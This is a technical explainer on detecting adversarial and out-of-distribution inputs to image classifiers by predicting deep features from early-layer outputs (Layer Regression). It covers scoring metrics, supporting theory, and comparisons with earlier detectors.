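# Detecting anomalous inputs by predicting a network's deep features from its early ones

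## Anomalous inputs, network layers and how detectors are scored

A neural network that classifies images assigns a category to every image, including images unlike anything in its training data and images altered to mislead it. Anomaly detection is the study of how to notice such inputs. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Known anomalies are scarce and differ widely, so researchers usually fit a model to normal data alone and treat a large departure from it as a warning. The model can describe the inputs themselves or what happens inside the network, in particular how the results of its later steps depend on those of its earlier ones.

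ResNet-50, a common image classifier, passes a photograph through about fifty layers and, just before the final classification step, reduces it to a list of 2,048 numbers. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) trained a much smaller model to predict that list from parts of the outputs of three intermediate layers. When they altered photographs very slightly to make ResNet-50 misclassify them, the small model's predictions were much less accurate than on clean photographs. Their detector, Layer Regression, uses the size of the prediction error as its warning signal. In one of their examples, from speech recognition, the prediction error was 1.6 on an attacked audio clip and 0.13 on a clean one. The network transcribed the attacked clip slightly better, with a word error rate of 0.4 against 0.5, so comparing the two transcripts would not have revealed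 the attack.

### Layers and features

A layer is one step of a network's processing. It takes in an array of numbers and outputs another. Mumcu and Yilmaz write a network with n layers as nested functions, g(x) = aₙ(aₙ₋₁(… a₁(x))), where x is the input and a₁ is the first layer. In a classifier, the last layer's output, aₙ(x), is a probability for each class. The output of the layer before it, aₙ₋₁(x), is the feature vector.

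A classifier usually turns its feature vector into an answer in a simple way. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) split a classifier into an encoder, which produces the feature vector h, and a linear head, which computes Wh + b. The head outputs one raw score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the head is simple, nearly all of the recognition happens in the encoder. The encoder's early layers are close to the input and its deep layers are close to the output.

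Two designs dominate image recognition. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each number in an early layer depends on only a small neighbourhood of pixels, and later layers gradually draw on wider areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token, often adding an extra token used for classification. Its layers use attention, which gives every token a weighted mixture of the others, however far apart they are in the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far attention reached, averaging over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some attention units drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all of them drew on the whole image. Language models use almost the same machinery, with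 fragments of text in place of patches.

Both designs also contain residual connections, or skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the next layer receives x + Block(x). As *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) points out, later layers thus get the earlier features as well as what the block computed from them. The effect is stronger in vision transformers. Raghu and colleagues compared layers using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment and found that the early and deep layers of a vision transformer were far more alike than those of a ResNet. When they trained transformers without the skip connections in a single block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. Deep features are easier to predict from early ones in a network with such similar layers,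 but easier prediction does not necessarily make a better detector.

### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples

An input can be anomalous because of what it shows. Researchers call data in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a photo of a car given to an animal classifier. Its formal definition requires, roughly, that the training distribution assign almost no probability to the region where most of the OOD distribution lies. A blurred photo of a dog still counts as ID under this scheme, because its correct label is one the classifier can choose.

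Some OOD inputs are harder to detect than others. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because it shows other objects but comes from the same original pool of pictures. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that content doesn't clearly separate near from far, so for ImageNet they sorted the datasets by how badly the detectors of 2023 did on them. Other researchers divide the datasets differently. The nature photographs of iNaturalist are far-OOD in *OpenOOD v1.5* but near-OOD in the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), so a result on "near-OOD data" means little unless the datasets are named.

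An adversarial example is anomalous because an attacker has altered it to mislead the network. The attacker starts from an image x that the network classifies correctly as y and searches for an altered image x′ that maximizes the network's loss, its measure of error on the label y. No pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε, commonly 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly calculates which tiny change to each pixel would raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and brings the image back within the limit if the step exceeded it. The result looks like the original to a person.

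An attacked picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and researchers disagree about whether an OOD detector should flag it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) treats such an image as in-distribution by definition, and in its tests, with changes of at most 1/255, OOD detectors flagged few attacked images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) also describes adversarial examples as perturbed in-distribution data, but counts it as a failure when a detector misses them, because the classifier still gets them wrong. An attack pushes the class probabilities towards a wrong class, often to near-certainty, whereas an unfamiliar object tends to leave them spread out.

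### From prediction error to a verdict

Regression means fitting a function that outputs numbers rather than a category. Here the numbers are the entries of the feature vector, and the small model that predicts them is the regressor. The prediction residual is the difference between the features the network produced and those the regressor predicted. Mean squared error summarizes the residual as one number, the average of its squared entries. If the network produces (2, 0, 1) and the regressor predicts (1, 0, 3), the squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, and the mean squared error is 5/3, or about 1.67. Squaring gives large differences disproportionately more weight than small ones.

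Mumcu and Yilmaz use a multi-layer perceptron as the regressor. In this basic kind of neural network, each layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Theirs has two hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the mean squared error on clean data. It uses no anomalous inputs, so nothing in the training keeps the error low on them.

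The detector uses the error as a score and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, it flags an input x when the score S(x) is at least the threshold λ and accepts it otherwise. Lowering λ catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on the application, so researchers mostly compare detectors by how well their scores separate normal inputs from anomalous ones.

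Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five anomalous inputs score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. With five of each, there are 25 pairs to check.

| Anomalous score | Normal scores below it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 |

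The anomalous input wins 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. A perfect detector reaches 1, and coin-flipping gives 0.5.

FPR95 is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. With only five normal inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 7. The detector then also accepts the anomalous inputs that scored 5 and 6, which makes FPR95 40%. Nearly all of this error comes from one unusual normal input. If it had scored 4.5 instead of 7, the AUROC would have been 1 instead of 0.92, and FPR95 would have been zero.

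The name FPR95, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is ambiguous because it depends on which group counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, treats ID inputs as positive, while *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD inputs as positive. Read literally, the later convention would set the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and then count false alarms. On the toy scores, that means flagging everything from 5 upwards, including one of the five normal inputs, which gives an FPR95 of 20% instead of 40%. In practice the older reading persists. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, labels OOD inputs positive but still sets the threshold so that 95% of the ID data is classified correctly.

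Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are in practice. A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs raises 500 false alarms for every 10,000 normal inputs. If ten anomalies are mixed in with those 10,000 and the detector catches them all, 98% of its alarms are still false.

### When the ranking runs backwards

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank anomalous inputs below normal ones. If we reverse the sign of every toy score, the anomalous input has the higher score in only 2 of 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.08. This also happens with real detectors, and it is the clearest evidence that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting attacks are separate tasks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested both tasks on 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Their scores included softmax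 confidence, which is the probability of the top class and marks an input as suspect when low, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the mean of normal data, scaled by the data's spread in each direction.

| Test inputs | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (far-OOD) | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) | 0.853 | 0.801 |
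| PGD attack, ε = 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.723 |
| PGD attack, ε = 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 |
| PGD attack, ε = 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.875 |

A stronger attack makes the network more confident in the wrong class, so a detector that relies on confidence scores the image as more normal. The AUROC of 0.023 on these attacked images is far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and reversing the score would raise it to 0.977. But the same reversal would lower the AUROC on house numbers from 0.890 to 0.110, so it can only fix the detector if the type of anomaly is known in advance.

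On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance detects PGD attacks better than softmax confidence does, but it is worse at detecting natural OOD images. With a ResNet-50, Lorenz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9995 for Mahalanobis distance under a PGD attack and 0.04 for softmax confidence. On natural OOD images with the same architecture, Zhang and colleagues report 0.55 (near) and 0.74 (far) for Mahalanobis distance, against 0.76 and 0.85 for softmax confidence. Success against one attack also does not guarantee success against another. In the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.53 against a single-step attack and to 0.49 against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the network's answer.

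### Families of detector

Most of the detectors discussed here are post-hoc: engineers add them to a trained network without retraining it. They differ in what they measure.

Output-confidence detectors use only the logits or probabilities and flag inputs on which the network is unsure. Distance detectors flag feature vectors that lie far from normal ones, measured for example by Mahalanobis distance or by distance to the nearest stored examples. Reconstruction detectors learn to compress and rebuild normal data, and flag inputs they rebuild badly. Projection detectors find the directions in which normal feature vectors vary most and score a new vector by its subspace residual, the part that falls outside those directions. Other detectors, including Layer Regression, score the relations between layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also takes this approach, looking for adversarial examples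 through inconsistency between layers.

No family of detectors is best everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent winner among nearly 40 methods on four benchmarks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than the design of the score. Layer-relation methods could in principle catch anomalies that distance and projection scores miss. Those scores depend on the feature vector alone, so they miss an anomaly whose vector resembles normal ones. A prediction residual can be large even for an ordinary-looking vector if that vector does not fit the early features that led to it, as when an image with the early features of a cat produces the deep features of a dog.

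## Theory: when a prediction across layers should fail

Mumcu and Yilmaz start from the observation that successful attacks change a network's answer by altering the image too slightly to notice. The small difference grows into a large one somewhere between the first layer and the last. A regressor that takes its input from layers where the difference is still small should therefore predict roughly the deep features of the unaltered image, while the network's actual deep features are very different.

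### The two inequalities

Let x be a clean image and x′ its attacked version. The attacker solves

maximize L(g(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and y is the correct label as a vector, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest absolute entry of a vector.

Mumcu and Yilmaz make two assumptions about this problem. The loss rises and falls with ‖g(x) − y‖∞, the largest gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. The network is also highly accurate, so its output on the clean image, g(x), can stand in for y. An attacker who maximizes the loss then also maximizes the change in the network's output. Since the first layer sits next to the input, where the change is capped, and the last layer is where the attacker makes it as large as possible, they conjecture that

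d₁ = ‖a₁(x′) − a₁(x)‖∞ < dₙ = ‖aₙ(x′) − aₙ(x)‖∞.

Next they bring in a regressor f that maps a₁(x) to aₙ(x). They require f to be stable, meaning that a small change to x changes the prediction by no more than a small amount δ. They also assume that the attack leaves the first layer's output close to its clean value. The prediction then barely moves while the actual output moves a long way, and they conclude that

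‖f(a₁(x′)) − aₙ(x′)‖∞ > ‖f(a₁(x)) − aₙ(x)‖∞.

In words, the prediction error is larger on the attacked image than on the clean one.

The working detector departs from this scheme: it predicts the feature vector aₙ₋₁ instead of the class probabilities, uses several intermediate layers instead of the first, and relies on squared error because the largest absolute entry is awkward to optimize. To check that the inequalities survive these changes, Mumcu and Yilmaz ran PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images and measured a normalized change for the first layer and for the feature vector:

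d̃ᵢ = ‖aᵢ(x′) − aᵢ(x)‖₂ / (‖aᵢ(x′)‖₂ + ‖aᵢ(x)‖₂).

Here ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The measure is 0 if the attack leaves a layer's output unchanged, and it never exceeds 1. Two vectors of equal length at right angles give 0.71. The feature vector changed more than the first layer's output did, and the regressor's error was larger on attacked images than on clean ones, as both inequalities predict.

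### Which steps hold up

The assumption about the loss is exactly true for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so none can be larger than that, and the largest gap between the output and the label is 1 − p. Lowering p raises both this gap and the loss.

Replacing the output with the feature vector is also reasonable, because an attack cannot change the predicted class without moving the feature vector. Suppose that on the clean image the logit of the correct class y exceeds the logit of another class j by a margin m. If w_y and w_j are the linear head's weight rows for these classes, the feature vector has to move by at least m / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ before the two logits are equal. The smaller the margin, the smaller the change an attack needs, so the minimal changes that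 DeepFool makes may leave a detector little to find.

The conjecture cannot hold for every network. If a network's first layer ends by replacing negative values with zero, we can multiply that layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and divide the next layer's weights by 1,000 without changing the network's output on any image. The same attacks still fool it, but d₁ is now 1,000 times larger. Because dₙ is a difference between probabilities, it cannot exceed 1, so the inequality fails when the factor is large enough. The normalized measure avoids this problem because the factor cancels, but it then describes a regularity of trained networks that has to be checked by experiment.

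Even where deep features do change more than early ones, a larger prediction error does not automatically follow. Let D be the distance that the attack moves the deep features, e the regressor's error on the clean image, and δ the distance that the attack moves the prediction. By the triangle inequality, the error on the attacked image is at least D − e − δ. It is certain to exceed the clean error only if

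D > 2e + δ.

An attack can change a deep feature and still reduce the regressor's error. Suppose a single feature is 0 on the clean image and the regressor predicts 1, so the error is 1. If the attack moves the feature to 1.5 without changing the prediction, the error falls to 0.5. With 2,048 features, this is unlikely to happen by chance, because the attack's change is usually nearly at right angles to the regressor's existing error. Their squared lengths then roughly add, so the error grows. But an attacker who knows about the detector can search for changes that line up with the existing error.

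Another limitation is that the inequality compares an attacked image with its own clean version, which the detector never has. The detector instead compares the error with a threshold set on other clean images. If the regressor predicted the clean version unusually well, the error can grow several times over without crossing that threshold.

### Why the regressor has to be imperfect

Let F be the function that the network's own layers apply to the early features to compute the deep ones. A regressor identical to F, given the whole early layer, would have a residual of zero on every input, whether it is a clean image of a cat, an attacked one, a house number or random static. Detection therefore works only if the regressor matches F on normal data and differs from it on other inputs.

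F also violates the stability condition. An attack succeeds because a small change in the early features produces a large change in F's output. The detector therefore needs a regressor that is nearly as accurate as F on clean images and much less sensitive to small changes around them.

In Layer Regression, the regressor differs from F partly because it is far smaller and learns only from clean data, but neither difference guarantees an error on attacked images. A larger regressor, trained for longer, might come close to F on those images too, so a lower error on clean data does not by itself mean a better detector. A firmer limit is that the regressor receives only part of the early layers' output. If the deep features depend on the missing numbers, no regressor can work them out exactly. Under squared error, its best prediction is the average of the deep features that normally accompany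 the numbers it has.

Stability could also fail because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even ones with a very different architecture. Mumcu and Yilmaz name this as a weakness of VLAD, their earlier detector, which compares the network's answer with that of a second model. A regressor trained to imitate a network's features is also a second model, so if an attack on the network moved the regressor's prediction in the same direction, the residual would stay small. Layer Regression's high detection rates against standard attacks suggest that this seldom happens when the attacker ignores the regressor.

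A regressor that predicts poorly on inputs unlike its training data does so even when those inputs are harmless. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, which also relies on small models fitted to clean data, raised too many false alarms when the input data changed in harmless ways. In five such cases, resetting the threshold with clean examples from the new conditions brought the false alarm rate back to 4.50–5.36%, against a target of 5%.

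That detector reconstructs earlier layers from the last one and combines the result with a test of how stable the output is. Reversing the direction of prediction weakens the perfect-regressor objection, because a classifier normally discards information between its early and deep layers. Different early features can therefore lead to the same deep ones, and when they do, no model can recover the early features exactly, however large it is.

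*A Few Large Shifts* also directly tests the idea that fooling a network disturbs the relation between its layers. For each of 1,000 successful PGD examples, it compares the change to the image that would most increase the classification error with the change that would most reduce the reconstruction score. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite, had a median of −0.762 and was negative for 99.8% of the examples. A step towards the wrong answer thus usually made the layers less consistent. Informed attackers could still find a compromise between fooling the network and keeping its layers consistent. When they optimized against the whole detector, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the system classified correctly or flagged only 21% to 23% of the images.

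### What the residual leaves out

The argument so far does not cover naturally unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of a house number is not a slightly altered picture of an animal, so there is no clean version for its early features to stay close to. The regressor has to extrapolate, and because it was never trained to match the network on such images, its prediction may be far from the network's actual deep features. But the residual could also be small. Given an almost featureless image, for example, the regressor and the network could both return something close to the average feature vector.

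Probability theory gives a more exact account of what the score can detect. Write u for the early features and h for the deep ones. The log-probability of the pair splits into two terms:

log p(u, h) = log p(u) + log p(h | u).

The first term measures how common the early features are. The second measures how common the deep features are among inputs with those early features. Suppose that on normal data the deep features scatter around the prediction f(u) in a bell curve, with the same variance σ² in every direction. Then

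−log p(h | u) = ‖h − f(u)‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

Ranking inputs by squared residual is then the same as ranking them by the second term alone. If some deep features are harder to predict than others, the two rankings agree less closely, because the hardest features dominate an unscaled squared error.

For example, suppose an early feature u and a deep feature h each follow a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The best prediction of h from u is 0.9u, and the variance of the prediction error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

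At the point (1, −1), both values are ordinary, since about a third of normal inputs lie at least that far from the mean on either feature. But the predicted deep feature is 0.9, so the residual is −1.9. Squaring the residual and dividing by 0.19 gives a score of 19, which only about one normal input in 77,000 would reach. At the point (3, 2.7), the early feature is so unusual that only about one normal input in 370 lies as far from the mean. But the deep feature matches its predicted value of 2.7 exactly, so the residual is zero and the detector accepts the input.

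| Point (u, h) | Early feature alone, u² | Deep feature alone, h² | Scaled squared residual | Both terms, u² + residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| (3, 2.7) | 9 | 7.29 | 0 | 9 |

The threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs is 3.84 for each of the three single scores and 5.99 for the combined score. The residual score flags (1, −1) but misses (3, 2.7). The deep feature alone, which is what a distance detector measures, flags (3, 2.7) but misses (1, −1). The combined score flags both points, but it requires modeling the distribution of the early features, which number in the thousands in a real network. Its higher threshold also makes it somewhat less sensitive. For example, the point (0, 0.97) has a scaled residual of about 5, so the residual score would flag it and the combined score would not.

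A mismatch stands out more clearly when the early feature predicts the deep one better. With correlation ρ, the scaled residual at (1, −1) is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 for a correlation of 0.5, 19 for 0.9 and 199 for 0.99. Accurate prediction on normal data therefore helps, unless the correlation is exactly 1 for every input. As in the perfect-regressor objection, the deep feature then always equals the early one, so the point (1, −1) can never occur and there are no mismatches to detect.

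### Where in the network an attack takes effect

The theory requires attacks to change the early features little and the deep features a lot. *A Few Large Shifts* provides the most direct measurements. It compares each clean image with an altered version at every layer, calculates the squared change per feature, and divides it by the same quantity one layer earlier to get a growth factor for each step between layers. It then sets a limit for each step using harmless alterations (crops, flips and random noise), so rescaling a layer's weights would not affect the comparison.

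Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, growth exceeded the limit at one or more steps for 87.51% of attacked images and 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the total, so most of the growth occurred at one step. Some images attacked with two strong methods, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, stayed within the limit at every step, and the authors describe their hypothesis as dependent on the setting. If most of the growth comes before the layers that supply a regressor's input, the prediction can move along with the deep features and the residual may stay small.

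*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) compares clean and attacked examples layer by layer, using five kinds of attack, two types of convolutional network and three image datasets. The examples usually differed most in the last layers, but the fast gradient sign method, a simple single-step attack, was already easy to detect in earlier ones. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) includes an illustration in which an attacked handwritten 3 produces a visibly noisier pattern than a clean 3 early in a ResNet-18. That attack used an ε of 0.2, more than six times the common limit of 8/255, so the illustration is weak evidence about subtler attacks.

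The main challenge to the premise comes from Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*. They made two-dimensional plots of feature vectors from clean and attacked images after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50. The two groups already differed substantially after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth.

They also tested which layers make a network vulnerable. They divided networks into six modules, trained them on ordinary images, then reset some modules and retrained only those on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the networks became robust only when the retraining included the early modules. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness but had little effect on clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the middle modules mattered as well.

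These results fit with growth across layers, because a change can be small and still be very unusual. Suppose early features normally vary by about 10 in most directions but by only 0.01 in one. A shift of 0.1 in that direction is ten times the normal variation, yet it hardly affects the vector's length. The normalized change of Mumcu and Yilmaz would be close to zero, while Mahalanobis distance would be large. Two-dimensional plots like those of Siddiqui and Breuel mostly show which vectors are neighbours, so they reveal such a difference but not its size.

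Such a shift is a problem for a regressor, though, because clean data hardly varies in that direction, so training does little to determine how the prediction responds to it. We can then no longer rely on the stability that Mumcu and Yilmaz assume. The early features may also contain evidence of the attack themselves, but that evidence belongs to the term log p(u), which the residual leaves out.

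Networks trained on attacked images are a harder case. Siddiqui and Breuel found that the features of clean and attacked images largely overlapped in these networks, in both early and deep layers. They infer that the attacks that still succeed turn one natural-looking set of features into another, and that detectors designed for undefended networks will fail. They did not test a detector based on prediction across layers, but if an attack gives an image the early and deep features of another class, the residual will not distinguish it from a clean image.

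The layer at which an attack appears to take effect also depends on how one measures vulnerability. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) builds on a framework that measures a layer's robustness by how much an attacker must alter two images before the layer gives the same output for both. A layer that never gives two different images the same output counts as perfectly robust, since later layers could in principle undo any damage. The framework therefore attributes all vulnerability to the layers that reduce the number of features. It is uninformative about the intermediate layers of convolutional networks, which usually have more features than the image has pixel values, so Wang and Cullina pass each layer's output through a random projection to fewer dimensions before measuring it. Similarly, a regressor that receives only part of a layer's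 output may lack information about the image that the full layer retains.

### A proof of amplification

In May 2026, Mumcu and Yilmaz proved a theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Data via Provable Adversarial Noise Amplification* that gives sufficient conditions for adversarial changes to grow across layers. They note that earlier methods had relied on this growth without a formal justification.

A single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix shows why conditions are necessary. If the matrix triples the first feature and halves the second, a change of 0.1 to the first grows to 0.3, while a change of 0.1 to the second shrinks to 0.05. These factors, 3 and 0.5, are the matrix's singular values. An attacker looks for directions that the network stretches, but the network's weights determine whether such directions exist and whether the next layer stretches the result again. Making every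 singular value larger than 1 would guarantee growth, but random noise would then grow too, so growth alone would no longer distinguish an attack from a harmless disturbance.

Mumcu and Yilmaz use the theory to design both a network and a detector. They train the network with a custom "spectral" loss (in this field, the term often refers to singular values) and choose an architecture that strengthens the growth. A lightweight detector then uses the stronger signal while the network runs. They report that it works against state-of-the-art attacks and against an adaptive attack they built to defeat it.

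The theorem's conditions may not hold for an ordinary pretrained network, because standard training does not aim for them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still amplify attacks, and the measurements on ResNet-50 and in *A Few Large Shifts* indicate that many networks do. The special loss and architecture were probably meant to produce a stronger signal than ordinary networks provide. Getting that signal requires training the network for it, which gives up the main convenience of a post-hoc detector. Amplification alone also does not guarantee a large prediction residual. The deep features must move further than twice the regressor's clean error plus the shift in its prediction, and both depend on how the regressor is built.

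## Building the detector: layers, regressor and score

Layer Regression adds only one small model to a network, whereas earlier detectors that compared a network's layers kept a copy of the training data or fitted separate models to many layers. Most of the ideas behind Layer Regression already appear in those detectors.

### Earlier detectors that looked inside the network

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) compared each input with the training images at every layer. Their method finds the k training images whose outputs at a layer are most similar to the new input's. For each possible class, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. It then calculates what share of a set of held-out images had a count at least as high for their correct class. The method predicts the class with the largest share. Papernot and McDaniel call this share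 credibility and use it to measure how well the training data supports the prediction.

They used 75 neighbours per layer and, on two of their three datasets, 750 held-out images. A network with four layers would give 300 neighbours in all. If 280 neighbours of a panda photo are pandas, the count for "panda" is 20, the number of neighbours from other classes. If 600 of the 750 held-out images have counts of 20 or more, the credibility is 0.8. An attacked panda might have pandas as neighbours in the first two layers and school buses in the last two. The count would be 150 for either class, and if only 15 held-out images reach 150, the credibility is 0.02.

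This method already uses the mismatch between early and deep layers that Layer Regression relies on. But it needs labels and must store the training images' outputs at every layer. The first layer of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 numbers per image, so storing that layer alone for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about four terabytes without compression.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, modelled the relation between layers more directly. Ideally, they would have joined the outputs of each pair of consecutive layers and learned which combinations are normal. But one of their networks had a layer with 802,816 outputs, and they judged that a model with twice as many inputs would predict poorly. They therefore reduced each layer's output to a guess at the class by freezing the network up to that layer, attaching a new softmax layer and training only the new part. For each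 pair of neighbouring layers, they then trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, to recognise which pairs of guesses normally occur together. In their example, "bat" at one layer and "bird" at the next is plausible because the animals share features, while "dog" followed by "bird" is suspicious.

NIC also fits a separate model to each layer. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) calls all of these models regressions and counts 2R − 1 of them for a network with R hidden layers. The term is misleading because Ma and colleagues fit every model to output 1 on clean inputs, not to predict one layer's features from another's. The pair models approximate the joint probability p(u, h) of neighbouring layers in reduced form, whereas a prediction residual reflects only p(h | u).

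NIC's results suggest that relations between layers can be a weak signal for some attacks. On ImageNet, its single-layer models alone detected 99% to 100% of attacks that limit the change to each pixel, while its pair models alone detected only 25% to 53%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the first few layers, whose features are too primitive to give good pair models. Against DeepFool, the pair models did better, detecting 81% of attacks compared with 53% for the single-layer models. Layer Regression was tested mostly on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, so its high scores need a different explanation from NIC's. It predicts across many layers instead of one and uses the features themselves instead of class guesses. Either difference could matter, but nobody has tested them separately.

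*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* fits an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to each of several layers. Each autoencoder produces two numbers, its reconstruction error and the length of the compressed vector, and a final classifier combines them. The reconstruction error was much more useful than the vector length. Like the regressor in Layer Regression, the autoencoders learn only from clean data. But each one sees only its own layer, so it cannot detect a mismatch between two layers whose outputs are each ordinary.

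Researchers in industrial inspection had also used errors in predicting deep features. *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) traces the idea to Uninformed Students, which trains several convolutional networks to imitate a teacher network's features. But the students predict those features from the image rather than from the teacher's early layers.

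| Detector | What it keeps or fits | How it relates layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) | All training outputs at every layer | Compares the neighbours' labels |
| NIC (2019) | One model per layer and one per pair | Learns which class guesses occur together |
| Layer-wise autoencoders (2020) | One autoencoder per chosen layer | Combines separate scores at the end |
| Layer Regression (2024) | One regressor | Predicts deep features from early ones |

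Mumcu and Yilmaz describe Layer Regression as the first universal and efficient detector to exploit the uneven effect of attacks on a network's layers. Its new contribution was to predict the network's final features directly from its own early outputs, and to reduce computation by discarding most of those outputs. Exploiting the uneven effect and training on clean data alone both had precedents. *A Few Large Shifts* appeared the following year and works mainly in the opposite direction. It also presents layer inconsistency as a new paradigm.

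### From layer outputs to a score

To set up the detector, an engineer chooses a few layers, r₁ to r_m, and a slice of each one's output. A slicing function sᵢ keeps the same positions for every image and discards the rest. Joining the slices end to end gives the regressor's input:

v(x) = [s₁(a_r₁(x)), …, s_m(a_r_m(x))].

The regressor f, a perceptron with two hidden layers, predicts the feature vector aₙ₋₁(x) from v(x). If the feature vector has p entries, the score is

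S(x) = ‖f(v(x)) − aₙ₋₁(x)‖₂² / p.

This mean squared error is both the training loss and the anomaly score. In pseudocode:

```
train(clean_images):
    for each batch x of clean_images:
        run the network on x
        v = join(slices of the chosen layers)
        h = feature vector
        loss = mean((f(v) - h)^2)
        adjust the weights of f to lower the loss

score(x):
    run the network on x
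    v = join(slices of the chosen layers)
    h = feature vector
    return mean((f(v) - h)^2)
```

The network has to process each input only once, because the early outputs and the feature vector both come from the same run.

The 2025 paper defines a score but no threshold. In an earlier version of the work, *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) also set a threshold. They sorted the errors on K clean inputs from smallest to largest and took the one at position Kθ/100, rounded down. With 10,000 inputs and θ = 95, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest error, so 5% of those inputs score above it. They specify errors on the training data, which are usually smaller than a fitted model's errors on new data. A threshold set this way would therefore wrongly flag more than 5% of clean inputs in use. Clean images kept out of the training would be a safer basis.

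### The detector for ResNet-50

ResNet-50 consists of blocks with three convolutions each. Mumcu and Yilmaz take slices from the middle convolution of the fifth, eighth and thirteenth blocks. Each size in the table gives the number of channels (the maps that different filters produce), then the height and width of each map. The full sizes are for a standard ResNet-50 with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

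| Block | Full output | Slice | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 128 × 28 × 28 | 5 × 28 × 28 | 3,920 |
| 8th | 256 × 14 × 14 | 50 × 7 × 7 | 2,450 |
| 13th | 256 × 14 × 14 | 10 × 14 × 14 | 1,960 |
| Total | 200,704 numbers | | 8,330 |

The regressor predicts 2,048 features from 8,330 inputs, which are about 4% of the values the three layers produce. Keeping the first few channels is as good as choosing them at random, since their order has no meaning. But height and width correspond to positions in the image, so the 7 × 7 slice of the eighth block covers only the top left quarter.

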